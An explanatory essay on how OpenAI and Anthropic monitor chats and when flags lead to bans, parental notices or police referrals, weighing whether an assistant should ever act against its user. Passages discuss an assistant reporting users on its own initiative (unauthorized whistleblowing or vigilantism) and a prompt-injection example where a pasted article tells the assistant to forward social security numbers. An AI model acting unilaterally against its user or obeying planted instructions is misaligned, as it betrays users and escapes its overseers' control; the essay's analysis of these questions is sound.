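# When an AI assistant's judgment of its user should lead to action against that user

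## How a judgment made in a chat can lead to action against the user

People often tell AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude things they would tell few others. Both companies monitor these conversations for signs of prohibited or dangerous use, and what they conclude can lead them to close a user's account, alert a parent or pass the conversation to the police. Governments took up the question of when companies should do so in early 2026, after it came out that OpenAI had banned the perpetrator of an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, months beforehand and had not told the police.

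Some people think an assistant may refuse to help but should never act against its user. Others would leave any action to the company's staff, or require the company to report serious threats. A few would let the assistant itself report grave wrongdoing. These positions all concern the same process, which is easiest to understand by following a single message through it.

Suppose a man who lost his job last week types to an assistant late at night, "I gave that place eleven years, and my manager is going to pay for what he did." He may be planning to sue, to post a nasty online review, or to hurt someone. Quite possibly he is planning nothing and will feel better by morning.

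### Three judges

The assistant, the AI model that writes the replies, can ask the man what he means. The sentence looks like a complaint if he goes on to ask what an employment lawyer costs, but like a threat if he asks when the manager usually leaves the office. The main public account of how OpenAI handles such cases is its post *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026). According to the post, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering factual, historical or preventive questions without the operational detail. The company also trains the model to respond to patterns, since a message that seems harmless alone may look worse at the end of a long conversation or beside earlier ones.

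A classifier is an automated system, separate from the assistant, that scores conversations for signs of prohibited or dangerous use. Companies use classifiers because no staff could read everything that hundreds of millions of people type. A high score flags the conversation for review inside the company.

A human reviewer, a member of the company's staff, reads the flagged conversation and decides what follows. OpenAI says it has reviewers because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer looks at the surrounding conversation and the account's behavior over time. But the reviewer works from a record, and OpenAI describes no step in which staff ask the user what the words meant.

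The consequences for the man can then range from a mild annoyance to an arrest. The table lists them roughly in order of severity, as things stood at the two companies in early December 2026.

| Consequence | Can it be undone? | Who learns of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes. The user can explain or rephrase. | The user |
| Warning | The user can contest it. | The user and the company |
| Ended chat | The user loses that conversation; repeated endings can lead to a pause. | The user and the company |
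| Flag | A reviewer can dismiss it. A user who does not know of it cannot contest it. | Company staff |
| Suspension or ban | A temporary suspension runs out; the user can appeal a ban. | The user and the company, and sometimes a teenager's parent |
| Notice to a parent or chosen contact | No. The user can only explain afterward. | One relative or friend |
| Referral to the police | No. The police decide what happens next. | The police, and possibly a court and the press |

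A flag costs the user nothing by itself, but most of what stands below it in the table starts with one.

### Refusals, warnings and ended chats

The fired man has not asked for anything, so the assistant has nothing to refuse. It might sympathize, suggest a lawyer, or try to calm him down. The assistant has to consider refusing only once he asks for something he could use, and OpenAI has recently become stricter about such requests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes in detail a post that OpenAI published on October 30. If recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT is to answer more conservatively when the information could be misused. It might therefore give a less detailed answer to a question about a building's alarm system because of what the man wrote about his manager a few days earlier.

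In the same post, OpenAI said ChatGPT "will be able to automatically end the chat" when a conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. Furious messages over ten evenings might look like fixation in a way that a single furious sentence does not. After ending several chats this way, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The company said these safeguards would begin rolling out within weeks, but it gave no date for any single one. As Bot Mutiny points out, OpenAI also did not define "warning signs." It is unclear whether the assistant or a separate classifier decides to end the chat, since "automatically" could describe either.

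Warnings are an older tool. Anthropic says on its support site that it warns users if it believes their prompts violate its Usage Policy, and it gives an email address for anyone who thinks a warning was a mistake. It warns business customers who build on Claude through its API based on the level of violations across their whole account, so the conduct of a few end users can lead to a warning for the customer. OpenAI users can appeal a warning through a link in the email that notified them.

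OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on November 16, 2026, announced measures to interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), a user who seeks material that sexualizes children sees a warning screen with a link to specialized support and loses access to their account for 24 hours. Repeat offenders risk losing access permanently.

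### OpenAI's review, step by step

If a flag goes up on the fired man's conversation, the process in OpenAI's April post takes over.

The process begins with automated detection. OpenAI lists its tools as classifiers, reasoning models (AI models that work through a problem before answering), blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The man has uploaded no file and probably used no blocklisted term, so a classifier or a reasoning model would have to detect his sentence. The scores at which these systems raise a flag are adjustable, but OpenAI does not publish them. In a February letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy promised to periodically reassess the thresholds used to detect potential violent activity (O'Leary, 2026).

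Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, with limited access to information about the user and under confidentiality rules. They can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find that the user broke a rule, find that the user may carry out an act of violence, or send the case up for closer review. Breaking a rule is different from being dangerous. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version in force since November 20, prohibit using the service for threats, intimidation or harassment. If the fired man asked ChatGPT to turn his sentence into a message to the manager, he might well break that rule without intending to hurt anyone. Someone who did intend violence could use the service without breaking the rule.

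When reviewers find an offense that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Detection does not always work. O'Leary acknowledged that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. Users can appeal an enforcement decision, and OpenAI reviews the appeal to confirm the outcome. The OpenAI usage policies also allow the company to withhold access on broader grounds, when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

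OpenAI investigates a smaller number of cases more deeply, only when conversations show signs of potentially serious real-world harm. Investigators assess the overall level of risk using what the company calls structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement. Most cases, including most bans for violence, involve only the company and the user.

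O'Leary explained that OpenAI had not reported the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 because staff saw no "credible and imminent planning." The company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a person may be about to carry out an attack without having discussed its target, means and timing with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer that account under the newer criteria. The fired man's sentence includes a target but no weapon or date, so a reviewer looking for a plan would find none. A reviewer applying the flexible criteria can still treat the case as imminent if the rest of his conversations point that way, so more depends on the reviewer's judgment of him.

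OpenAI has not published the structured criteria, and its April post does not define "imminent" or "credible." In the post, OpenAI does not commit to telling users about a flag, review or referral. It also does not specify which police force it contacts, how much of a conversation it hands over, or how long a dismissed flag stays attached to an account. Users can appeal enforcement decisions but not referrals, which would be hard to take back anyway. Some of this may change, because OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. But Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not committed to publishing particular figures, such as referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

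### Notices to parents and chosen contacts

OpenAI has two options between banning a user and calling the police. Both involve notifying someone close to the user, and both work only if the user has agreed in advance to be linked to that person.

The older one is for teenagers. In September 2025, OpenAI launched parental controls that let a parent and a teen aged 13 to 17 connect their accounts. At launch, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025), a message that suggested a serious safety risk went to a human reviewer, and if the reviewer agreed there was danger, the parent got an email, a text message and a notification in the app. Parents never get the conversation itself. According to OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the notice includes only the information a parent needs to support the teen. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in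 ChatGPT* says that either side can disconnect the accounts at any time, so a teenager who expects an alert can remove the parent first.

The list of things that trigger a notice to parents has grown. At first it was acute distress, chiefly signs of self-harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) added the deactivation of a linked account for breaking the company's rules on violent threats or acts. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced that notices about eating disorders were coming. By the end of October, Bot Mutiny reports, the company was also working on notices for when it pauses a teen's account because the teen repeatedly discussed violence. If the user who wrote the angry sentence were sixteen and had lost a weekend job, a linked parent would hear about a deactivated account but perhaps not yet about a paused one. OpenAI's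 *Introducing parental controls* (2025) also raised the possibility of contacting the police or emergency services if the company could not reach a parent.

In addition to using the age a user gives, OpenAI's systems estimate who is under 18 and move those users to the teen version. An adult misjudged as a teen can prove their age through an outside verification company. The mistake would restrict what the adult can ask, but it would not by itself lead to anyone being notified, because no parent has linked an account.

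The other arrangement, for adults, is an optional safety feature that OpenAI launched in May 2026 and describes in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with the contact directly. A small team of trained people reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. The contact receives a short message only if the reviewers agree that the concern is serious. The message gives the user's name and the general reason, but includes none of the chat. The user can remove the contact at any time.

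OpenAI's current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, is narrower than the launch post because it refers to suicide rather than self-harm. On that page, OpenAI also makes an unusually firm promise that a conversation will not go to human review under this feature, and the contact will not be told anything, unless the user has received the notice that a contact may hear from ChatGPT. OpenAI makes no such promise in its April post about reviews for violence. The fired man's sentence would not set off the feature, even if he had named his sister as his contact, because what he wrote concerns harm to somebody else.

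### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic describes its enforcement more briefly. Its *System Trust and Reporting* page, last updated on July 23, 2026, explains that a Safeguards Team designs the detection and monitoring used to enforce the company's rules, and that users who break them may receive a warning or have their accounts suspended or terminated. The page reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Anthropic's support site lists the grounds for a ban as repeated violations of the Usage Policy, breaches of the terms of service, and opening an account from a country where Claude is not offered, so the figure is not a count of people judged dangerous.

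A banned user can still log in, and must do so to reach the appeal form. From the same screen, the user can delete the account or export its data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has put an organization's account on hold for unusual activity, the organization's members can also request a review, even if their own accounts are in good standing.

*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the version of Anthropic's privacy policy in force since September 10, which allows the company to share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property." The wording differs from OpenAI's in ways that could matter to the man with the grudge. It does not require the harm to be imminent, and it covers property, so a plan to wreck the manager's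 car might qualify. It also only permits Anthropic to share the data, whereas OpenAI's post describes when the company does notify the police.

Most of what is known about how Claude conversations reach the police comes from the police. Constantin reports that deputies arrested a Florida woman in September 2026 for allegedly threatening a sheriff's office in a Claude chat. According to the investigators' arrest report, Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, the woman's statements were severe enough to be sent to a human review team, and that team reported them. This sequence resembles OpenAI's, but it is the investigators' account, and Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case. In the commentary *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the technology consultant Brinsa (2026) counts two such referrals within six weeks and complains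 that the company has published no threshold for either.

### Referrals and legal demands

In the cases so far, the company sees something in a conversation and decides, without an order, to tell the authorities. This decision is called a "referral". Police can also obtain a conversation by demanding it, and the two routes are easy to confuse because both end with police having the chat log.

When the police demand a user's data from a company, they already suspect someone. In the United States, they generally need a search warrant to obtain what a person wrote, and a judge issues one only on evidence of probable cause. Account records such as a name or login times usually require less. When the company refers a user to the police, nobody outside the company has tested the grounds before the information leaves it, and the police may not have known of the person until then. The company could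 refer the fired man on the basis of his chats alone, whereas a warrant for those chats would have to rest on something he did elsewhere.

In an emergency request, police ask a company for data because they believe a life is at risk, and the company generally decides for itself whether to comply without a court order. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026, along with 146 requests for content and 620 for other account data. These figures exclude referrals OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

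US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police, so a company has little discretion once it knows about the material. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079. More than four in five of Anthropic's reports came from matching files against known material, which does not require guessing what a user meant.

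Private parties can make demands too. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page links to a separate procedure for subpoenas and other requests in civil cases. If the fired man does sue for wrongful dismissal, his old employer's lawyers may try to obtain the sentence about his manager, even if every automated system and reviewer let it pass.

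## The view that an assistant should refuse but never act against its user

The man who lost his job may have told an assistant about his manager because there was nobody else he wanted to tell. The most protective of the four views would let the assistant only refuse to help him hurt the manager. The assistant should not alert anyone, look through his files for evidence, or pretend to help while giving him useless answers.

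The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People tell assistants things they would otherwise tell only a doctor, a lawyer or a diary.
2. Companies offer the assistant to each user as the user's own helper.
3. A helper that may inform on the person it serves is not that person's own.
4. An assistant that refuses to help with harm does no harm itself.
5. The assistant's part therefore ends with the refusal, and preventing the harm is a job for others.

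The first premise is easy to accept. Business Today (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach." TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) says people also bring it legal and health concerns.

The second premise is more doubtful. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, defends something close to it. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange argues that a developer becomes a fiduciary when it builds an assistant that expresses attentiveness and concern, because the design invites the user to rely on it. Fiduciary law typically enforces such an undertaking even where a contract disclaims it, so a disclaimer in the terms of service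 might not remove the duty. But companies do not describe their assistants as belonging to the user alone. Anthropic names three "principals" for Claude: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its API, and the end users. A defender of the view can reply that the problem is this mismatch between how the assistant is presented and whom it serves, and that a company should either make the assistant belong to the user alone or stop presenting it that way.

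The fourth premise holds if the man asks how to build a bomb and the assistant declines. It is weaker if the assistant answered some innocent-looking questions about his old office last week, since a refusal now comes too late. The conclusion also requires that the assistant have no duty to protect a stranger. Most people would expect a neighbor who overheard a murder plan to tell somebody. Defenders answer that some roles release people from this expectation, so the argument depends largely on what those roles require.

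### Loyalty and confidentiality

Loyalty means acting in the user's interest and not letting others turn the assistant against the user. Confidentiality means not passing on what the user said. Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) treats loyalty and confidentiality as separate duties, alongside a duty of care. An assistant can break either of those two while keeping the other.

UMKC School of Law's *Model Rule 1.6* gives the example of a lawyer who secretly profits from a client's information. The lawyer is disloyal even without telling anyone. An assistant would be disloyal in the same way if it learned of the man's dismissal and steered him to a law firm that paid the company a commission. Catholic law on confession has a rule for each duty. The Apostolic Penitentiary (2019), a Vatican court that deals with matters of conscience, explains that one canon forbids a priest to betray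 the penitent in words or in any other manner. The next forbids him to use what he heard to the penitent's detriment, even if there is no danger of anyone finding out.

An assistant can also break confidentiality without being disloyal. If the man wrote that he meant to kill himself and the assistant told his sister, it would be breaking his confidence to save him. Whether that is loyal depends on whether loyalty means obeying people or serving their best interests, a question that Richards and Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) raises. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adopts the best-interests reading for AI because a user's instructions will always be incomplete.

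Loyalty to a user's best interests does not by itself rule out informing on him, which is a problem for the refuse-only view. If the police stop a man on his way to kill someone at his old office, he will not spend the rest of his life in prison for murder, so someone could argue that even reporting him to the police is in his best interests. The refuse-only view therefore also needs a rule of confidentiality, or a version of loyalty that gives more weight to what the user actually wants.

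### Proposals for loyal assistants

The idea of a loyal AI system comes mainly from worries about financial conflicts of interest. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) discusses assistants like Alexa and Siri, which might recommend a product because it benefits the company that makes the assistant. The paper calls a system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible, and puts the user's interests first. It also suggests that an AI system could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer, since the system presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect.

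Their loyal assistant would be "primarily responsive to the interests of the user" unless the user asked it to do something illegal. They allow some flexibility even about the law. If a passenger on the way to the hospital asks a self-driving car to go five miles per hour over the limit, the assistant might point out that this is illegal and let the passenger take responsibility.

Aguirre and colleagues also consider an objection from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In his example, a man has accidentally promised the same evening to his wife, for their anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general, and his assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would consider other people because its user would, and that the most advanced systems should also have some hard ethical limits. When a request seems wrong,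 the assistant could ask the user to think again and then wait for instructions. They admit that none of this would stop people who want to do harm, and call that an inevitable consequence of giving powerful tools to free people.

The refuse-only view is close to this, but extends it from hidden sales pressure to reporting users to the police. That extension is not obviously justified, because an assistant that favors the company's products benefits the company at the user's expense, while a company that reports a planned shooting mostly benefits the person who would have been shot. *AI loyalty* gives other people's interests some minimum weight, and a defender of reporting could argue that a person's interest in staying alive deserves much more than that minimum.

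*Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the law on people who act on behalf of others and observes that AI agents do not by default show their users the "single-minded loyalty" expected of human agents. It concludes that a duty of loyalty is needed, partly because users may not know that a conflict exists and partly because writing instructions against every possible betrayal would be exhausting. But it warns that adapting the common-law duty to AI agents is difficult.

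### Information fiduciaries

In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, the legal scholar Jack Balkin (2014) pointed out that lawyers, doctors and accountants may not disclose sensitive information about their clients or use it against them, and that clients can sue if they do. He argued that the law could impose the same duty on some online services, even if they had never promised it in a contract. Courts might then also require the government to get a warrant before obtaining sensitive information from these services.

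In Balkin's theory, a fiduciary may not disclose sensitive information to the client's disadvantage without permission. But the government may impose a duty to disclose if it has a very good reason, and an online company's obligations need not match those of a psychotherapist. A report that a statute requires is therefore easier to fit into the theory than a referral that a company chooses to make.

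In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen doubt that the idea suits large companies and fear that it would make people complacent about their power. Their main example is Facebook, and some of their objections apply to AI assistants better than others.

Khan and Pozen point out in *Symposium*, a summary of the essay, that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. AI companies with investors have the same problem. A company that expects to be blamed for the next attack also has its own reason to report doubtful cases, even if that harms the people it reports. Khan and Pozen also object that doctors need sensitive information to do their work, whereas Facebook demands it as a condition of using a network. This objection applies less to assistants, because an assistant can't give useful advice about a dismissal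 without knowing what happened. For their last objection, about consent, they cite surveys in which over two-thirds of Facebook users did not know that the company collected data to classify their interests and traits. Users of an assistant may know just as little about who can read their chats.

Lange tries to avoid these objections by claiming less. The account covers only assistants that people use over long periods, and Lange offers it as an addition to regulation. But the account also creates a problem for the refuse-only view. It says developers owe users a duty of care, which includes monitoring for harms that build up over weeks, such as delusions or dependency, and having a procedure for responding to them. A company could meet this duty by studying users in aggregate, but Lange concedes that the obligation to know is "also a form of power over the user." A developer that can detect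 a delusion forming over three weeks can probably also detect a growing grudge.

### A privilege for AI conversations

Altman has suggested a different kind of protection. He told The Atlantic, according to Business Insider, that society might decide there should be "some version of AI privilege," like the privileges covering talks with doctors and lawyers. In July 2025, according to Business Today, he complained that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce people's most sensitive chats. A later blog post, quoted in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, said an AI account might be "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have."

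A legal privilege allows people to keep certain communications out of court. It would help the fired man if his old employer's lawyers demanded his chats, but it would not by itself stop OpenAI from choosing to give them to the police. To prevent that, a law would have to add a duty of confidentiality, which binds the listener even outside court. OpenAI would also benefit from a privilege, since it would have fewer demands to answer.

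US courts are already deciding, without a new law, whether users must hand over their AI chats. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defense notes he had drafted with Claude. A Texas court then ruled the other way about a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute, according to the Hebrew article *You Consulted AI Before Going to a Lawyer* (Gil, 2026). By September, the Washington Post had found 12 legal cases in which chat histories had been used, according to *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026). For now, users cannot know in advance how a court will rule.

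Some participants in online debates about AI safety want to go further and give the assistant its own role, like that of a lawyer or priest, with a code that everyone knows. An assistant would then report people no more readily than a lawyer would. These participants think this is safer than asking a model to work out the best action from scratch each time it hears something alarming. They also distrust the alternative, in which a few companies whose models everyone has to use decide what the state hears. Another argument is that training an assistant to work secretly against its user whenever it thinks this is right would make it harder for developers to notice one that does so for bad reasons, whereas training it to refuse openly would not.

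Critics reply that lawyers, priests and therapists get their special position from statutes, licenses and contracts, and that telling a chatbot it is a lawyer creates none of these. They are right about current law, but Altman proposes changing the law, which requires deciding which of these professions an assistant should resemble.

### What lawyers, doctors and priests actually do

Lawyers keep secrets partly for the public's sake. The American Bar Association reasons in the preamble to its model rules that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so to obey the law, if they know that their conversations are private. This is a good argument for letting the fired man talk. If a lawyer or an assistant explains what he could win in court, he may decide to sue rather than take revenge.

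But lawyers may disclose a client's information in some circumstances, and some states require it. The ABA's Model Rule 1.6 provides that a lawyer "may" reveal information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, while the Illinois rule uses "shall," as an advisory opinion from the Illinois State Bar Association (ISBA, 2017) notes. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) also makes disclosure compulsory. Missouri leaves the decision to the lawyer, and the comment in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (2017) cites the "overriding value of life and physical integrity." The Ohio rules, as reproduced in OBLIC's *Rule 1.6* (2019), permit disclosure to save a life, though they acknowledge that this permission may discourage clients from talking.

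"Reasonably certain" is a demanding test. The lawyer who wrote to ISBA had a client addicted to heroin, and asked whether he had to tell the judge in order to save the client's life. ISBA answered that addiction alone was not enough, because the danger was too remote and uncertain, although a history of suicide attempts might change the answer. In examples ISBA cited from an authoritative summary of the law, a lawyer may speak up if a client has set a device to burn down a building where people live, but not if a client's product carries a slight statistical chance of injury in unlikely circumstances. The fired man's sentence, on its own, makes harm far less certain than the device does.

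The exception used to be narrower. An older version of the model rule, which UMKC School of Law quotes, covered only a client's criminal act likely to cause "imminent" death or substantial bodily harm. FindLaw gives the example of a company that dumps plutonium, which will poison people years later. A lawyer could not reveal the dumping under the old wording, but could once the ABA dropped the imminence requirement. OpenAI loosened its own criteria after Tumbler Ridge for a similar reason.

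Another exception bears on the fourth premise. The Model Rule, as reprinted by ANA (2024), an advertisers' association, lets a lawyer disclose client information to prevent or repair serious financial injury from a client's crime or fraud, if the client used the lawyer's services to commit it. A lawyer who has unwittingly helped may therefore do more than stop helping. An assistant that polished a fraudulent letter to investors before it understood the scheme would also have helped unwittingly, but the refuse-only view would allow it only to decline to write the next letter.

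Health professionals' duty of confidentiality is not absolute either. Therapists in many US states must sometimes act to protect a patient's likely victim, a requirement that goes back to California's Tarasoff ruling. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that if an AI agent owed its user the confidentiality a doctor owes a patient, that duty would also have justified exceptions. They discuss a smart speaker that overhears a terrorist plot and a smart house that detects marijuana in a teenager's room. They think it is unclear whether either device should contact the police, but they favor very strong privacy in the home and want governments to take a position.

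Only the priest's duty of secrecy has no exceptions. According to the Apostolic Penitentiary, a priest must keep a confession secret whatever the penitent admits, even if the priest withholds absolution (the forgiveness of sins) or the penitent later permits him to disclose it. So if a man confesses a plan he does not intend to abandon, the priest can refuse him absolution but must tell no one. This is almost exactly the refuse-only view. However, the Apostolic Penitentiary does not extend this rule to other professions. It quotes the Church's teaching that their members may break a secret if nothing else will prevent very grave harm.

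Talking to an assistant on a company's servers is less confidential than confessing to a priest. Church law requires secrecy from the interpreter and anyone else who learns what was confessed. Classifiers and reviewers may see what a user tells ChatGPT or Claude, and the companies use them to decide whether to act against the user. Slavkovik and colleagues describe an AI agent as having at least "two masters," because the producer can inspect and change its inner workings while the user can only adjust its behavior.

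Defenders can respond by applying the rule only to the assistant, which would never report anyone, while leaving the company free to scan chats as long as it tells people so. This would be easier to implement, but a user who finds police at his door may not care whether the model or an employee sent them. Defenders can instead apply the rule to the company too. I think that would be a significant change, since OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up referrals they already make, but it fits the third premise much better.

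### Closing the account

Suspension is easier to reconcile with this view than a referral. A company that closes the man's account stops him from using its service against his manager, and the manager, the police and his next employer learn nothing. Lawyers have an equivalent right to stop representing a client.

A ban still uses what the man said against him, and the rule for priests would forbid that. A defender can answer that loyalty governs how you treat people while you serve them and does not require you to serve them forever. On this view, the company should tell him that it is ending the service, let him appeal and take his data, and keep its reasons to itself.

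The last condition matters because even the news that someone has withdrawn can reveal a secret, since people who hear that a lawyer has suddenly quit may guess why. Arkansas still allows that notice. In *Matter of Arkansas Bar Ass'n*, a 1985 order, it added wording to make clear that the confidentiality rule does not stop a lawyer from giving notice of having withdrawn. OpenAI's notices to parents about accounts deactivated over violent threats reveal more. Such a notice could be consistent with the view only because the teenager agreed to link accounts with the parents, and only if the teenager understood what that meant.

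How much a ban protects anyone depends on how much the user needed the service. The Tumbler Ridge attacker got around OpenAI's ban and carried out the attack.

### A plan that only the assistant has seen

Suppose the fired man writes that he has bought a gun, that his manager leaves by the side door at six, and that he will be waiting there tomorrow. Nobody else knows this, and he asks only for help with a letter to his daughter. The assistant has no dangerous request to refuse, and closing his account would only end the conversation.

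A lawyer who heard this could call the police under the ABA's rule, and would have to in Illinois or North Dakota. A priest who heard it in confession could not, because a confessor may not speak even "to prevent a serious and imminent evil," according to a Vatican official quoted in the Catholic Herald. But the Church believes that this secrecy comes from God, and a software company can't give that reason for its privacy policy. Some governments have not accepted the reason even from priests. CBS News' *Vatican court rejects laws obligating priests to report sexual abuse* describes civil laws that require priests to report abuse they learn of in confession.

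The best reply is to judge the rule by all the conversations it would cover, because nobody can write a rule that applies only to real plans. A rule that lets an assistant report this man also applies to novelists, to people with violent thoughts that horrify them, and to a great many people who are furious but will do nothing. It is therefore crucial to know how often such judgments are wrong. The man may also have written down his plan only because he thought the chat was private. If he had expected a report, he might have kept quiet, and then the manager would be no safer and the assistant would have had no chance to talk him out of it. Only evidence can show how many people would hold back.

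The assistant can do more than refuse. It can ask him to give the gun to a friend tonight, urge him to call a crisis line, and ask what his daughter would want him to do. People sometimes change their minds, but it would be reckless to count on it.

This reply works well against letting assistants report on suspicion, but less well against a narrow exception for a plan with a weapon, a place and a time. Lawyers in Illinois have such an exception, and people there still hire them. A defender could accept the same exception for assistants and have a person make the decision, but the rule would then no longer be "never." A classifier at OpenAI or Anthropic would probably have flagged the conversation, so a defender who applies the rule only to the assistant can leave the manager's safety to the company's staff. A defender who also applies it to the company has to accept that the manager may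 die because everyone who knew of the plan kept it secret.

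## The view that the company should decide, not the assistant

On a second view, which OpenAI and Anthropic both hold, the company's staff may report the fired man but the assistant may not. The assistant declines to help him hurt his manager and tells him it is worried. A classifier flags the conversation, and the company's staff then decide whether to ban him or call the police.

If he wrote about the gun and the side door, the assistant would contact nobody, but the company's staff might still call the police, who could be waiting at six. This view therefore does little to protect a user's secrets. Its supporters argue instead that the staff will make fewer mistakes than the assistant, and that others can correct the mistakes they do make.

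### Why the assistant is badly placed to decide

Anthropic describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude in a long document it calls a constitution, which it also uses to train the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude often can't verify who it is talking to, understand the wider situation or stop to consult a colleague. The assistant can't tell whether the manager exists or whether the man is drafting a crime novel in the first person. An investigator at OpenAI can read months of the account's history, look for other accounts, ask a psychologist and take an hour over the case, while the assistant has to reply within seconds.

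This argument was stronger when assistants forgot everything between chats. OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to notice warning signs across conversations, so the assistant may know as much as a reviewer does about ten furious evenings. An assistant that can search the web could also check whether the man's old employer is real. Staff still have some advantages, such as access to account records, but their overall advantage is shrinking.

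Staged evidence is a more lasting problem. Anyone who wanted to hurt the fired man could type a murder plan into his unlocked laptop. If the assistant called the police by itself, the trick would work within minutes, like hoax emergency calls that send armed officers to a stranger's house. An assistant that reads email and web pages can also be fooled from a distance. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who pastes in an article containing a planted instruction. It tells the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. ChatGPT is supposed to ask the user about the instruction and send nothing. A forger could plant a false confession in the same way. The forger could fool staff too, but would have to get past both the automated system and the reviewer, who might notice that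 the confession came from an unfamiliar device.

An assistant's mistakes also repeat, because all copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its replies. Askell and colleagues warn that the copies therefore tend to make the same choices and errors. Suppose people ask an assistant for ten million violent scenes a week, and it mistakes one request in 10,000 for a real plan. If it could contact the police, it would report a thousand innocent writers every week until somebody noticed. A police officer who made the same kind of mistake would affect only one town. But a company's system can repeat mistakes too, since a classifier is also one model applied to everybody, and a badly written company rule applies everywhere. Human review helps only if the reviewers think about each case.

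A company can also be held accountable for its decisions. A court can order it to produce records and pay damages, and a government can demand an explanation, as Canada's did after Tumbler Ridge. Nobody can sue Claude, and if someone asked a model months later why it had reported a man, it might give a plausible explanation that had little to do with the real cause. Appeals let a company correct individual errors and notice repeated ones. Unfortunately, OpenAI's users can appeal a ban but not a referral, where the stakes are higher.

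Another of OpenAI's reasons is control over the model. The Model Spec lists acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)" among the goals that a model must not adopt, alongside self-preservation, evading shutdown and earning revenue for OpenAI. A model that decides on its own to enforce the law has adopted a goal that nobody gave it. Even a developer who approves of that goal might worry about what other goals the model would adopt.

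Tumbler Ridge is a counterexample, because OpenAI's staff had the time and context that an assistant lacks and still did not tell the police. Supporters can reply that the company was able to find the error and change its criteria for every later case. That is an advantage, but OpenAI changed the criteria only after the attack.

### What the companies have put in writing

Anthropic's rule is the more tentative of the two. Under the constitution, dated January 21, 2026, Claude may raise concerns in the conversation, propose alternatives, ask for further authorization or decline to take part. It may also report a problem through a designated channel if someone with the proper authority has allowed it. But Claude should "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option," at least for now. Askell and colleagues explain that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes would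 have serious consequences, and that society has not set up support for AI whistleblowers. They concede that the rule can lead Claude to behave less well than an exemplary human professional would. The rule is not among the constitution's few absolute prohibitions, which include helping to build biological weapons.

OpenAI's wording is more absolute. "No other objectives," the section of the October 27, 2025 Model Spec that forbids whistleblowing, has "root" authority, so no user, business customer or system message can override it. According to the Spec's next paragraph, OpenAI itself uses automated monitoring and, after human review, may refer cases to law enforcement if they involve "an imminent threat of serious physical harm or other severe public safety risks." The phrase "other severe public safety risks" allows referrals for more than the imminent and credible harm to others that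 OpenAI named in its April 2026 post.

The Model Spec also covers a situation close to the fired man's. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer but should "in no circumstances" message them on its own. So ChatGPT could help the man write to his manager but could not warn the manager about him.

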